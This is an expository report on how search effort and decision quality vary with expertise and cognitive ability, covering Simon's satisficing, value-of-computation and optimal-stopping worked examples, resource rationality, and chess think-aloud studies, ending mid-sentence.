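# How search effort and decision quality change with expertise and cognitive ability

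## What do search, expertise and maximizing mean?

In psychology, economics and computer science, *search* means examining possible actions, explanations or pieces of information before making a decision. People differ widely in how much they search. One person who needs a flat visits every address on the market, while another visits three and signs a lease. Researchers have studied whether more capable people search more than others, or less, or in better places. Their subjects include chess players, doctors, mathematicians, forecasters, consumers and, more recently, AI systems. Their results are hard to compare, partly because *maximizing* can mean either examining every option or ending up with the best result.

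### The vocabulary of search

Suppose forty flats in a city fall within a renter's budget. The *breadth* of the search is the number of flats the renter considers at the first step. Its *depth* is how far the renter follows the consequences of taking any one of them. For example, a flat may be far from work, so the renter would need a car, and therefore a parking permit. Each situation the renter examines along the way, real or imagined, is a *node*. A renter who compares twelve flats on rent alone examines twelve nodes, and so does one who picks two flats and thinks each through for six stages. The first search is broad and the second is deep, so counting nodes alone can mislead.

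Chess allows cleaner measurement because the rules fix the options at every point. A *ply* is one move by one player, so a move by White and Black's reply make two plies. A typical position offers somewhat more than thirty legal moves, so examining every sequence of moves takes about a thousand nodes at a depth of two plies and about a million at four. *Exhaustive search*, which means examining all or nearly all of the available options, is tedious but feasible with forty flats. It is not feasible in chess beyond the first few plies, so human players rely on *selective search*, examining only a few options that look promising.

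Chess also has a good measure of skill, the *Elo rating*, which officials compute from a player's results. Only the difference between two ratings matters. In the tables of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, a player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.64, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.92. Because the rating depends only on results and not on how a player thinks, researchers can test whether highly rated players search differently without having built the answer into their measure of skill.

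### Expected utility and Simon's alternative

Economists judge a decision by the *expected utility* of the option chosen, which is the worth of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey article *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble with equal chances of losing €10 and winning €20. If every euro matters equally to the gambler, the gamble is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5, so taking it is better than refusing. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the worth falls to zero. But utility doesn't always rise in proportion to money, and a person who needs that €10 for the train home may have good reason to decline even the first gamble. In principle, a renter does the same kind of sum when comparing a cheap flat that might be damp with a more expensive one that is certainly dry.

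Herbert Simon, who worked on both economics and psychology, doubted that anyone facing a complicated choice could do this sum. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) listed what the classical model of choice requires. The decision-maker must know all the alternatives, and must know or be able to compute the consequences of each. They must also be certain how to value those consequences, both now and in the future, and be able to compare them on a single scale, however different in kind they are. Our renter would have to know about flats that nobody has advertised yet, foresee what the neighbours would be like, and measure a balcony and ten minutes of commuting in the same unit.

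Simon had set out a replacement in two papers, published in 1955 and 1956. The first, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, criticized the "global rationality" of economic man, an imaginary person with ample knowledge, stable preferences and unlimited skill in calculation. Simon proposed a much simpler procedure, in which the decision-maker divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines alternatives one after another, and takes the first satisfactory one. His example was a house seller who has decided that $15,000 is an acceptable price. Similarly, a renter might insist on two bedrooms, a rent below €1,200 and a commute of under half an hour, and then take the first flat that meets all three requirements. The renter doesn't have to decide how many euros a bedroom is worth, because each requirement has its own threshold.

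The second paper introduced the name *satisficing* for this procedure. Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, quote its central claim that organisms "adapt well enough to 'satisfice'" but do not, in general, optimize.

Simon called the standard for a satisfactory option the aspiration level, and suggested that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. For example, a renter becomes choosier after seeing four acceptable flats on the first morning, but may give up on a second bedroom after three bad weeks. People can also respond to failure by looking for options they had not yet considered, and Simon described more persistent decision-makers as relying more on this. Such persistence is close to what people often mean by maximizing, although Simon was careful not to call it more rational. Whether it is worthwhile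 depends on what more searching requires and what it is likely to find, and he argued that people generally do not know either.

The 1955 paper was an argument, not an experiment. Simon drew on what he called casual empiricism, and rested much of his case on the absence of evidence that people perform the classical calculations in choices of any complexity. He made one small trial, using two positions from the middle of a chess game. He estimated that such a position allows about 10<sup>24</sup> legal sequences of moves over sixteen plies. Simon looked for a move that seemed to lead to a clearly won position, checked the opponent's possible replies, and dropped the move if one of them refuted it. This required him to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each position. Two positions and a rough estimate cannot establish how chess players in general think, but they show how much work a person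 saves by looking for a good move instead of the best one.

### Exhaustive search and outcome maximization

Satisficing is usually contrasted with maximizing, but "maximizing" has two meanings that are easily confused. In this report, *outcome maximization* means getting the best attainable result after accounting for the time, effort and money spent searching. Exhaustive search is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

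A renter who is new to the city views all forty flats over five weeks. He is easily swayed by fresh paint and morning sunlight, and does not think to ask about the heating, so he picks a handsome flat that is very expensive to heat. His search was exhaustive, but he chose poorly because he judged the flats badly. Another renter, who has lived in the city for years, can tell from the addresses alone that most of the flats are too noisy or too far from her work. She views three and takes one that suits her needs as well as any of the forty. Her search was short, though it drew on years of earlier experience.

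Even a renter with perfect judgment can end up worse off by viewing every flat. If each viewing costs €20 in fares and lost time, viewing all forty flats costs €800. If the best flat is worth €500 more to the renter than the worst, a renter who views them all and takes the best is still worse off than one who takes the worst after a single viewing.

Satisficing is also compatible with maximizing outcomes. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon showed that a house seller who knows how likely offers of various sizes are can calculate the best minimum price to accept. On any given day, that price equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offer and choosing optimally from then on.

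The same reasoning works for flats. Suppose that a renter can view at most three, must accept or refuse each on the spot, and has to take the third if he or she refuses the first two. Each flat's worth to the renter is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and viewings cost nothing. The calculation runs backwards:

- The third flat is worth 50 on average, so the renter should accept the second only if it is worth more than 50.
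- Half the time the second flat passes that test, and is then worth 75 on average. Otherwise the renter gets the third, worth 50 on average. A renter who has refused the first flat can therefore expect 62.5.
- It follows that the renter should accept the first flat only if it is worth more than 62.5. The whole plan yields about 69.5 on average.

No other plan does better under these conditions, yet the renter is satisficing at every step by taking the first flat that meets a set standard. Setting that standard is difficult because, as Simon pointed out, the calculation requires almost complete information about future offers. His more realistic seller starts with a high price, watches what offers come in, and adjusts the price. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) also count satisficing among the simple rules that can produce good choices when options arrive in sequence, because such rules can exploit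 how information is structured in the environment.

Simon later named the two ways of judging a decision in *From substantive to procedural rationality*. He called behaviour substantively rational if it serves the person's goals well, whatever thinking lay behind it, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Outcome maximization is close to substantive rationality, whereas how much someone searches is part of their procedure.

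In research on maximizing as a personality trait, Cheek and Schwartz draw a related distinction between the goal of choosing the best option and the strategy of searching through many alternatives. They observe that Simon's account of maximizing combined the two. Cheek and Ward (2019) provide some evidence that the goal and the strategy have different correlates. In *When Choice Is A Double-Edged Sword*, they found that people who want the best tend to report positive experiences with choice, whereas people who search widely tend to report negative ones. These findings concern how people feel about choosing, however, and a person may want the best, search for weeks, and still not get it. A study that measures whether people want the best, how widely they search, or whether they obtain the best option therefore does not establish the other two.

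### Expertise and cognitive ability

"More capable" is also ambiguous. *Expertise* is skill in one field, acquired through practice. *Cognitive ability* is general performance on tests of reasoning, memory and numeracy. A letting agent with twenty years' experience may have average test scores and still pick a better flat than a brilliant mathematician who arrived last week. But the mathematician may be better at comparing two complicated leases, and probably also at comparing pensions and phone contracts, where the agent's experience is of little use.

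Expertise and cognitive ability could affect search in different ways. Experts know which options are worth examining, so they might need to examine only a few. A better memory or quicker reasoning doesn't provide that knowledge, but it might make it easier to keep many options in mind. Studies of chess mostly concern expertise, while studies that relate test scores to economic choices concern cognitive ability, so results from one group of studies may not hold in the other.

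Experience can also point a search in the wrong direction. Simon describes a study he and Dearborn conducted, in which business executives read the same written case about a company. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organization. Their careers largely determined which problem they thought was worth solving.

### Three possible findings

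In 1957 Simon wrote that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Taken at face value, this suggests that people with more wits should satisfice less. But it leaves open whether they would do so by searching more or only by choosing better, and there are at least three possible findings.

Capable people may search more. If they think faster or more accurately, they gain more from each further step of thought and may continue after others stop. When choosing a flat, for example, they would view more flats or think further ahead about the consequences of taking each one.

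Capable people might instead search less because of *pattern recognition*, in which recognizing a familiar kind of situation brings a likely action to mind. For example, the experienced renter dismisses most of the forty addresses at a glance.

It could also be that capable people search more when the likely benefit justifies the effort. When choosing a flat, they would decide quickly if one was plainly better, and take longer if two were close and the lease was long. In technical terms, they would follow the *value of computation*, which is the expected improvement in the decision from thinking further, minus the time and effort that thinking takes.

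These are hard to tell apart. Someone who thinks longer about hard choices and less about easy ones may spend the same average time per choice as someone who spends equal time on everything, so averages can hide how people divide their time. People may also search more deeply but less broadly. Under a time limit, a fast thinker will examine more nodes than a slow one without having chosen to search more. A convincing study therefore has to record both how much effort people spent and where they spent it, and check separately whether their decisions were better.

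The answer matters in debates about the risks of advanced AI because some people expect more capable systems to behave more like maximizers, pursuing a goal as far as possible where a satisficer would stop. How much capable humans search is only indirect evidence about that expectation, since a system could examine very few options and still pursue a single result without limit.

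## Should a more capable decision-maker search more or less?

Whether more capable people should search more than others depends on what they are better at, so theory alone can't settle the question. People who can examine options quickly have reason to examine more of them, while those who start with good options have less reason to continue. Both conclusions follow from a rule that computer scientists developed to determine how long a program should keep computing.

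### The value of computation

A renter is choosing between two flats. She rates flat A 60 out of 100 and flat B 55, but she has not yet worked out the commute from B. Once she does, her rating of B will become either 75 or 35, with equal chances. If she decides now, she takes A and gets 60. If she works out the commute first, half the time she will take B and get 75, and otherwise she will take A and get 60, for an average of 67.5. Working out the commute therefore gains her 7.5 points on average, and she should do it if she minds the effort less than losing 7.5 points.

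If the commute could only move B to 58 or 52, she would take A either way, so working out the commute would be wasted effort.

In 1989 the computer scientists Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied this reasoning to programs that play board games. They gave a general definition in 1991, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computations involved. If the decision-maker will act straight after a single computation, this reduces to:

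value of computation = expected worth of the best action afterwards − worth of the best action now − cost

At each point, the decision-maker should perform the computation with the highest value. If no computation has a positive value, they should "stop thinking and act in the world" (*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, 2024).

Under this rule, the only reason to stop thinking is the time and effort it takes. If thinking took neither, more of it could never make the renter worse off on average, since she could still take A. This assumes that she draws correct conclusions from what she learns. When people have to estimate from limited experience, ignoring some information can make them more accurate, apart from any effort it saves.

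The words "continuing in the best way" are needed because steps that are useless on their own may be useful together. Suppose that the commute and the heating could each raise or lower flat B's value by 4. Neither alone could lift it above 59, which is too low to change the renter's choice. But one time in four both are favourable and B is worth 63, so checking both gains her 0.75 on average. She would miss this gain if she judged each check as though it were her last, because she would see no reason to make the first one.

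Russell and Wefald's program used that shortcut, although they showed that it is not valid in general. At the board game Othello, the program still soundly beat one using alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips only those moves that cannot affect the final choice. Both programs used the same formula for evaluating positions, and Russell and Wefald's examined significantly fewer nodes, so its advantage came from choosing better where to search.

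Choosing where to search also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that finding the best sequence of computations is harder than finding the best action, and that deciding how much effort to spend on it raises the same question again. A system that already reasons well may do better by skipping such calculations, because it reaches the same answer with less computation. In practice, a capable decision-maker needs a stopping rule that takes little computation.

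### A worked example

In some searches, a very simple stopping rule is exactly right. Suppose a flat's worth to a renter is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each viewing costs 0.02 and reveals that worth exactly, and the supply of flats is unlimited.

Let *z* be the net result the renter can expect from the best possible plan. After rejecting a flat, she is back where she started, because she cannot recover what she has spent and the next flat is a fresh draw. Continuing to search is therefore always worth *z*, so she should accept any flat worth more than *z* and reject the rest.

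To find *z*, imagine that she is holding a flat worth exactly that much, so that one more viewing is worth just what it costs. The next flat will be better with probability 1 − *z*, and if it is better, the average improvement will be (1 − *z*)/2. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain, which must equal the cost of a viewing, *c*:

(1 − *z*)² / 2 = *c*

With *c* = 0.02, *z* is 0.80. One flat in five meets this threshold, so the renter views five on average. The flat she accepts is worth 0.90 on average and the viewings cost her 0.10, so her expected net payoff is 0.80, equal to *z*.

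*Chapter 4. Applications. Markov Models*, from a mathematics text on optimal stopping, derives the same solution and shows that the rule doesn't change if the searcher can go back to earlier options, because a flat that fell short of 0.80 yesterday still falls short today. In the earlier example with three flats, the standard fell from 62.5 to 50 because the renter was running out of flats and could not go back.

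Fixing the number of viewings in advance does worse. Viewing forty flats and taking the best nets 0.18, and the best fixed number, six, nets 0.74. If she commits to six, she has to keep viewing after finding an excellent flat on the first day, and has to stop even if all six are poor.

### Cheaper looks and better candidates

A more capable renter might differ from this one in two ways. First, she might need less effort to examine each flat, perhaps because she reads floor plans quickly and can skip the visit. If each look lowers her payoff by 0.005 instead of 0.02, the same equation gives a threshold of 0.90, and she looks at ten flats on average.

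Alternatively, she might have better candidates. If she knows the city well enough to consider only flats worth between 0.8 and 1, a new flat is five times as likely to fall in any given interval above 0.8. The equation becomes 5(1 − *z*)² / 2 = *c*, and with *c* at its original value the threshold is about 0.91. Nearly half of her candidates pass, so she needs about 2.2 looks on average.

| Searcher | Cost per look | Worth of candidates | Average looks | Total cost of looking | Net result |
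|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original renter | 0.02 | 0 to 1 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Cheaper looks | 0.005 | 0 to 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Better candidates | 0.02 | 0.8 to 1 | 2.2 | 0.045 | 0.91 |
| Both advantages | 0.005 | 0.8 to 1 | 4.5 | 0.022 | 0.955 |

All four renters maximize outcomes, since none could do better given her search costs and candidates, but none searches exhaustively. The renter with both advantages looks at almost as many flats as the original one because one advantage increases search and the other reduces it. With candidates worth between 0.75 and 1, these effects would cancel exactly, and she would look at five flats and net 0.95. A researcher who counted only the flats would conclude that ability made no difference to search, and might miss its large effect on the result.

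Whether a decision-maker searches more or less also depends on what the researcher counts. The renter who can inspect flats faster looks at ten in half the time the original renter spends on five, so she searches more if the researcher counts flats but less if the researcher counts time.

Better candidates reduce search only because they are more alike. If every flat in the city gained 0.8 in value, the original renter would raise her threshold by 0.8 and still view five. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, proved a more general result for options that differ in search cost and in their range of possible values. Each option has its own threshold, which is higher when its possible values are more spread out. The searcher examines options in descending order of threshold and stops once the best value found exceeds every remaining threshold.

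This can lead to a surprising order of search. In Weitzman's example, an organization may develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10 per cent per period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the best plan starts with omega, because a success ends the search and a failure leaves alpha still available. That plan is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. The difference is small, but it shows that an expert who first examines an option that will probably fail is not necessarily making a mistake.

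Capability could also mean judging options more accurately. In the worked example, the renter sees each flat's worth exactly. If her impressions were unrelated to the flats' worth, she should take the first flat, for a net result of 0.48. If each impression were right half the time and random otherwise, and she could not tell which, she should view about 3.5 flats, for a net result of 0.61. So better judgement, like easier viewings, is a reason to search more.

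The example also leaves out learning. The renter knows from the start how flats vary, whereas a newcomer uses early viewings partly to find out. Weitzman lists this kind of learning among his model's omissions. Experienced people already know what a good option looks like, which gives them another reason to search less.

### Resource rationality and its critics

So far this is a theory of what people should do. *Resource rationality* is the idea that they roughly do it. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) defines the best mental strategy as the one, among those a particular brain can carry out, that gives the highest expected utility after subtracting the expected cost of thinking. Lieder and Griffiths do not suppose that people calculate this. They think evolution and learning have already found good strategies for most decisions, many of them simple. One is satisficing,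 which can be the best available policy where information is costly, as it was for the renter.

There is evidence that people come closer to resource rationality as they gain experience of an environment. If so, experts should match their effort to its value better than novices do. But people don't always match the two closely. For example, when they judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, they tend to gather more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires.

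The main difficulty is that researchers usually cannot observe the cost of thinking. In the worked example, viewing an average of two flats is optimal if each viewing costs the renter 0.125, viewing an average of ten is optimal if each costs 0.005, and always taking the first flat is optimal if each costs 0.5 or more. Researchers who choose the cost after seeing the behaviour can therefore make any average amount of search look rational.

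Bates, Sims and Jacobs made a broader version of this objection in a commentary published with the article. They pointed out that resource-rational models assume limited time in one field, limited memory in another and limited attention in a third. They argued that without some restriction on what may count as a limit, researchers risk fitting a convenient story to each finding. They proposed using a single limit throughout, the amount of information a mental system can carry.

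Lieder and Griffiths replied that minds have several kinds of limit, and that a limit on time differs from one on memory. They said researchers should measure these limits independently where they can, and otherwise judge a model by how well it predicts findings it was not built to explain. They conceded that such measurement is still difficult, which makes the models hard to refute in practice. They also described resource rationality as a method for generating hypotheses about the mind, and denied arguing that people are rational.

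This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the approach as evidence about people. A resource-rational model that fits the data shows that some set of costs would justify the behaviour, not that people face those costs.

An experiment can test the theory better by changing the cost by a known amount. Suppose that each look costs a participant a fee of 0.01 plus some private cost in effort, and that the participant takes five looks on average. If the participant is behaving optimally, the total cost must be 0.02, so the private cost is 0.01. If the experimenter raises the fee to 0.07, the total becomes 0.08 and the theory predicts an average of 2.5 looks. The first result already fixed the private cost, so a participant who still averages four looks is not behaving optimally. Games with a clock offer another way to measure the cost, which is why Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) used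 move times in chess to test the theory in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*.

### How to tell the effects apart

The final results in the table would not show why a renter did well. The renter with cheaper looks nets 0.90 and the one with better candidates nets 0.91. Their standards are just as close, since each accepts flats worth more than the amount they net. They differ in the flats they reject, because the first renter's candidates are worth 0.5 on average and the second's are worth 0.9. A study therefore needs to record the quality of every option a person considers, including the ones they turn down.

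The first option is especially informative because, if each renter had to take the first flat she looked at, the one with better candidates would get 0.9 on average and the one who views flats faster would get only 0.5. A time limit would give a less clear result, because the faster renter could view several flats in the time the other needs for one.

Researchers can also supply the options themselves, in random order. This removes any advantage in finding candidates, so if capable people still examine more options, they probably need less time or effort to examine each one, or judge more accurately. Recording the time per option helps to identify differences in effort, and comparing people's ratings with the options' actual value helps to identify differences in accuracy. Researchers should also consider the value of people's time, since a busy expert may give up more than a novice by spending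 an hour on search, and may stop early for that reason alone.

To find out whether people search more when more searching is worthwhile, researchers have to vary the stakes for the same person. If the differences between flats mattered four times as much and each viewing took the same effort, each of the four renters should view twice as many flats as before. Someone who always views five flats would have the right average for the original problem but would fail this test.

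## Do stronger chess players look at more moves?

Stronger chess players look further ahead, at least up to master level, but they don't usually consider more options for their next move. Whether they examine more positions in total depends largely on how hard the position is and how long they spend on it. Researchers took nearly sixty years to establish this, partly because the first experiment seemed to show that the best players in the world searched no more than strong amateurs.

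### De Groot's experiment

Between 1938 and 1943, Adriaan de Groot, a psychology student in Amsterdam who also played chess internationally, tried to find out why masters see good moves that weaker players miss. He showed each player an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to choose and play a move as they would in a tournament, while reporting every plan and calculation aloud (de Groot, 1978, *Thought and Choice in Chess*, the English edition of a 1946 Dutch book). Psychologists call this way of reporting thoughts the *think-aloud method*.

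Researchers then turn each transcript into a diagram of the moves the player imagined. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) gives an example from a Swiss player rated 2001. After describing the position for two minutes, he imagined capturing a knight, his opponent recapturing, and his own knight moving forward. The opponent's bishop could then retreat to either of two squares, and he saw no way to make progress. That line contains five nodes, is four plies deep, and adds one to his count of first moves. After 13 minutes he had examined 52 nodes and eight different first moves, and his deepest line was nine plies long. Gobet scored the player's chosen move 1 on a scale from 0 for a losing move to 5 for a winning one.

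These counts include only what players put into words. A master who dismisses a move at a glance may never mention it, so the method probably misses some of the moves players consider. De Groot also took notes by hand, while later researchers used tape recorders.

On the position de Groot used most, five grandmasters examined an average of 35 nodes and five experts (players rated 2000 to 2200) examined 31. The deepest line averaged 6.8 plies for the grandmasters and 6.6 for the experts, and the grandmasters considered an average of 4.2 first moves, compared with 3.4 for the experts. But the grandmasters chose much better moves, scoring 4.8 to the experts' 2.6, and took about ten minutes on average, compared with thirteen for the experts.

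De Groot's experts were relatively strong players, although summaries of this result often suggest that strong and weak players search alike. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) describe a rating system in which the average player has about 1500 points, so even the lowest-rated expert would expect to score more than nine points out of ten against an average player. Gobet and Charness (2006), in *Expertise in Chess*, describe the comparison as between world-class grandmasters and relatively strong players. De Groot published very little about anyone weaker, and for this position Gobet found only two usable transcripts from players below expert level.

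The sample was also very small. Each group had five players, who differed widely from one another, so the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference of four nodes is about 31 nodes either way. De Groot's figures are therefore compatible with grandmasters examining either twice as many nodes as experts or far fewer.

### Chunks and templates

If grandmasters examine no more nodes than experts but pick better moves, they must be examining better candidates or judging them more accurately. De Groot's memory experiments suggested how they do this. He showed players a position for between 2 and 15 seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory, and the stronger players did far better. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon reported that this advantage largely disappears when the pieces are placed at random. So masters are better mainly at remembering positions that resemble ones they already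 know. Later experiments found a small advantage even for random positions, which may contain a few familiar patterns by chance.

Chase and Simon proposed that players store familiar groups of up to five or six pieces as single units, which they called *chunks*. To identify chunks, they timed players as they rebuilt a position. Two pieces put down within two seconds of each other probably belonged to the same chunk if they were related in several ways, such as one defending the other. Recognizing a chunk also brings to mind a suitable move or plan, and some idea of who stands better. This would explain how masters can choose well after examining so little. Early estimates of how many chunks a master needs ranged from 10,000 to 100,000, and later computer simulations raised the figure for a grandmaster to at least 300,000.

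Players can remember several briefly shown boards at once, and a distracting task hardly affects their recall. The original theory had trouble explaining this because it assumed that storing a new chunk in long-term memory takes about eight seconds. In 1996 Gobet and Simon therefore added *templates*, larger patterns with a fixed core and slots that the player can quickly fill in. For example, a template for a familiar opening might fix the positions of the pawns and leave slots for the squares of the rooks and one bishop.

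According to Gobet, this knowledge makes looking ahead both easier and less necessary. It is easier because a familiar pattern can suggest a whole sequence of moves. This gives players a reason to search more, as easier viewings would for the renter in the previous section. It is less necessary because players look ahead partly to find out how good a position is, so a player who recognizes a position as winning can stop there. Gobet suggests that the main question for an expert player is when to stop searching, not how to search as deeply as possible.

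### Holding's case for search

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought Chase and Simon had overstated the role of recognition. In a 1985 book and a 1992 article, he argued that chess skill depends on search, evaluation and knowledge, that stronger players do search more deeply, and that de Groot had tested too few people to detect the difference.

In 1982 Holding and Reynolds showed players partly random positions for eight seconds. The stronger players remembered these positions no better than the weaker ones, but they still chose better moves after a few minutes' thought. If skill consisted only of recognizing familiar patterns, unfamiliar positions should have removed their advantage.

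Schultetus and Charness repeated the experiment in 1999 and added a second memory test after players had chosen their move. On this second test, the stronger players did remember the position better. Gobet and Charness take this to mean that the stronger players had formed new chunks while thinking, and so were relying on patterns. This weakens Holding's argument but doesn't refute it, because players who search a position more thoroughly would probably also remember it better.

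Holding also claimed that theories based on recognition cannot explain why stronger players search more deeply. Gobet disagrees and argues that recognition should make it easier to generate moves in the mind. Gobet finds it surprising that the differences in depth are so small.

### A larger test

In his own study, Gobet used de Groot's main position and a translation of the original instructions, but tested many more players across a wider range of ability. Fifty-one Swiss players took part in 1986, and Gobet excluded three who already knew the position. The other 48 formed four groups of twelve: masters (rated 2200 to 2450), experts (2000 to 2200), class A players (1800 to 2000) and class B players (1600 to 1800). They had up to 30 minutes to choose a move.

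Theories based purely on search and purely on recognition were each partly right. The search theory predicts that stronger players examine many more nodes and look further ahead. The recognition theory predicts that they consider fewer first moves and switch between them less often.

| Average per player | Masters | Experts | Class A | Class B | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes examined | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 | None |
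| First moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 | Masters and class A |
| Mean depth (plies) | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 | Masters and class B |
| Time (minutes) | 11.3 | 14.9 | 18.5 | 16.7 | None |
| Quality of move (0 to 5) | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 | Masters and both classes |

Class B players examined far fewer nodes than the other groups, but individuals varied so much, from 4 nodes to 177, that the difference could easily be due to chance. Experts did not differ significantly from any other group on any measure, which helps explain why de Groot found so little difference between experts and grandmasters.

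The clearest pattern is that stronger players examined more nodes for each first move they considered. Dividing the average number of nodes by the average number of first moves gives about 18 for masters, 12 for experts, 9 for class A and 7 for class B. Masters examined as many nodes as class A players, but on half as many first moves. They also tended to go straight back to the move they had just been examining, whereas class A players more often left a move and returned to it later. De Groot had called such repeated visits *progressive deepening*, and thought that players use them to make up for limited memory and to apply what they have learned from one line to another.

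Stronger players looked deeper on average, but their longest lines were not significantly deeper. The masters' deepest lines averaged 9.1 plies and everyone else's averaged 8. A class A player searched the longest line, at 23 plies. Gobet thinks this player could not judge the positions along the way, and so had to continue until he reached a very simple endgame that he understood.

Differences in search explained only part of why stronger players chose better moves. Rating accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in move quality. After Gobet removed the effects of mean depth, maximum depth and number of nodes, rating still accounted for 18 per cent. He attributes this remaining effect partly to recognition, though the experiment did not measure recognition directly.

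The study's main limitation is that it used only one position, which may have been too easy for the best players. A player who can judge the resulting positions correctly needs to look no more than nine plies ahead to see that White is winning.

### Does depth keep increasing?

In Gobet's sample, mean depth rose by about 0.6 ply for every 200 rating points. In a 1981 study of players rated between 1284 and 2004, Neil Charness found nearly the same increase, half a ply per 200 points. That is a small difference in depth for a considerable difference in playing strength. Gobet suggests that seeing slightly further than the opponent on every move may matter more than occasionally seeing much further, because it prevents more mistakes over a whole game.

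Charness proposed that search depth increases with skill up to about expert level and then stays the same. Charness also followed one Canadian player for nine years, while the player's rating rose from 1600 to 2300, and found no significant increase in depth. If depth had increased by half a ply per 200 points throughout, the player would have gained 1.75 plies. If it had stopped increasing at 2000, the gain would have been one ply. Either change would be hard to detect in a single player, so this case doesn't establish whether depth stops increasing at higher levels.

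In 1990, Pertti Saariluoma published results suggesting that the best players may even search less than players somewhat below them. Saariluoma gave players ten minutes to solve tactical positions, in which a precise sequence of moves wins. Players rated around 2200 searched more than either weaker or stronger players, examining 52 nodes at an average depth of 5.1 moves. Those at international master and grandmaster level examined only 23 nodes, at an average depth of 3.6 moves.

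Template theory offers an explanation if players first learn which moves suit a pattern and only later learn how to evaluate it. They would then search faster and deeper as they approach master level, and search less as they learn to judge positions without looking further ahead. But Gobet proposed this order of learning to fit results that were already known. When he simulated small groups of players on a computer, the amount of search also varied considerably by chance, so the decline among the strongest players may not be a general rule.

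Saariluoma also found that strong players often settle for a familiar solution. In positions where a player could force checkmate by either of two sequences, masters usually chose the one they knew, even though it took more moves. They were satisficing, but they still got the best possible result, since both sequences win the game.

### Harder positions and faster players

If strong players search little because they quickly recognize a good move, they should search more when a position is too hard for them to do so. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) tested players on complex positions and found that the stronger ones searched much deeper and faster, and examined many more of the positions that could follow. For the strongest players, these figures were sometimes ten times higher than in earlier studies.

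Campitelli's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise* (2003), which Gobet supervised, appears to describe the same experiment. Only four players took part: a grandmaster, an international master, an expert and a class B player. They had up to 30 minutes for each of three positions. One came from de Groot's book. Campitelli chose the other two, an endgame and a middle game, because solving them requires looking far ahead, and told the players that each had a single solution.

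| Average per position | Grandmaster | International master | Expert | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes examined | 370 | 405 | 153 | 88 |
| Nodes without repeats | 182 | 162 | 97 | 59 |
| First moves considered | 7.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| Mean depth (plies) | 13.8 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Nodes per minute | 12.3 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 3.2 |

The class B player's averages cover only two positions, because of a technical problem with the third. Mean depth rose by 2.4 plies for every 200 rating points, about four times as fast as in Gobet's earlier study, and the grandmaster's longest line reached 39 plies. More than half the nodes that the two strongest players examined were repeats, but they examined far more than the others even when repeats are excluded. The class B player considered the most first moves but followed them only a short way. The two strongest players each explored more than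 40 different lines per position, including those that branched off after the first move, which was about twice as many as the class B player.

In a separate test, Campitelli gave the same players at most ten seconds to find the first move in each of 49 tactical problems. The grandmaster solved 23, the international master 18, the expert four and the class B player two. The players who had searched most when given half an hour also did best on this test, which left almost no time to search. They were therefore not simply slower to recognize patterns than the players in earlier studies.

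The difficulty of the positions cannot fully explain the tenfold increase, however. On the position from de Groot's book, where Campitelli did not promise a single solution, the grandmaster examined 310 nodes and the international master 374. De Groot's two grandmasters had examined 25 and 45 nodes on the same position. The one who examined 25 was Max Euwe, a former world champion, who spent only seven minutes on it. Campitelli's grandmaster spent about four times as long and named moves nearly three times as fast, which together account for the twelvefold difference between the two.

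Campitelli suspects that some of de Groot's players had trouble treating the exercise as a real game. De Groot had to remind two of the five to do so, and he may have missed some moves while taking notes by hand. The extra search also did not clearly lead to better moves on this position. Campitelli rated the international master's move 4 out of 5 and the grandmaster's 3, while the class B player, who examined 90 nodes, also got a 4. But on the two positions with a single solution, the grandmaster and the international master found it both times.

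In a larger study, *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011) repeated the think-aloud procedure on two positions with six grandmasters, five international masters, six experts and five class A players. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the experts and class A players, and both groups searched substantially faster than players in previous studies. But Connors and colleagues concluded that their findings support de Groot's overall view and fit theories based on recognition. Faster search is not evidence against these theories if recognition is what makes players fast.

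### Inferring depth from the moves people play

Think-aloud studies depend on what players say, and talking may change how they think. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues instead used players' moves to infer how they search. They chose a game of intermediate difficulty because chess is too complex for models to predict individual players' moves well, and many laboratory tasks are too simple for anyone to plan very far ahead. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions.

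Their computer model chooses a move as follows:

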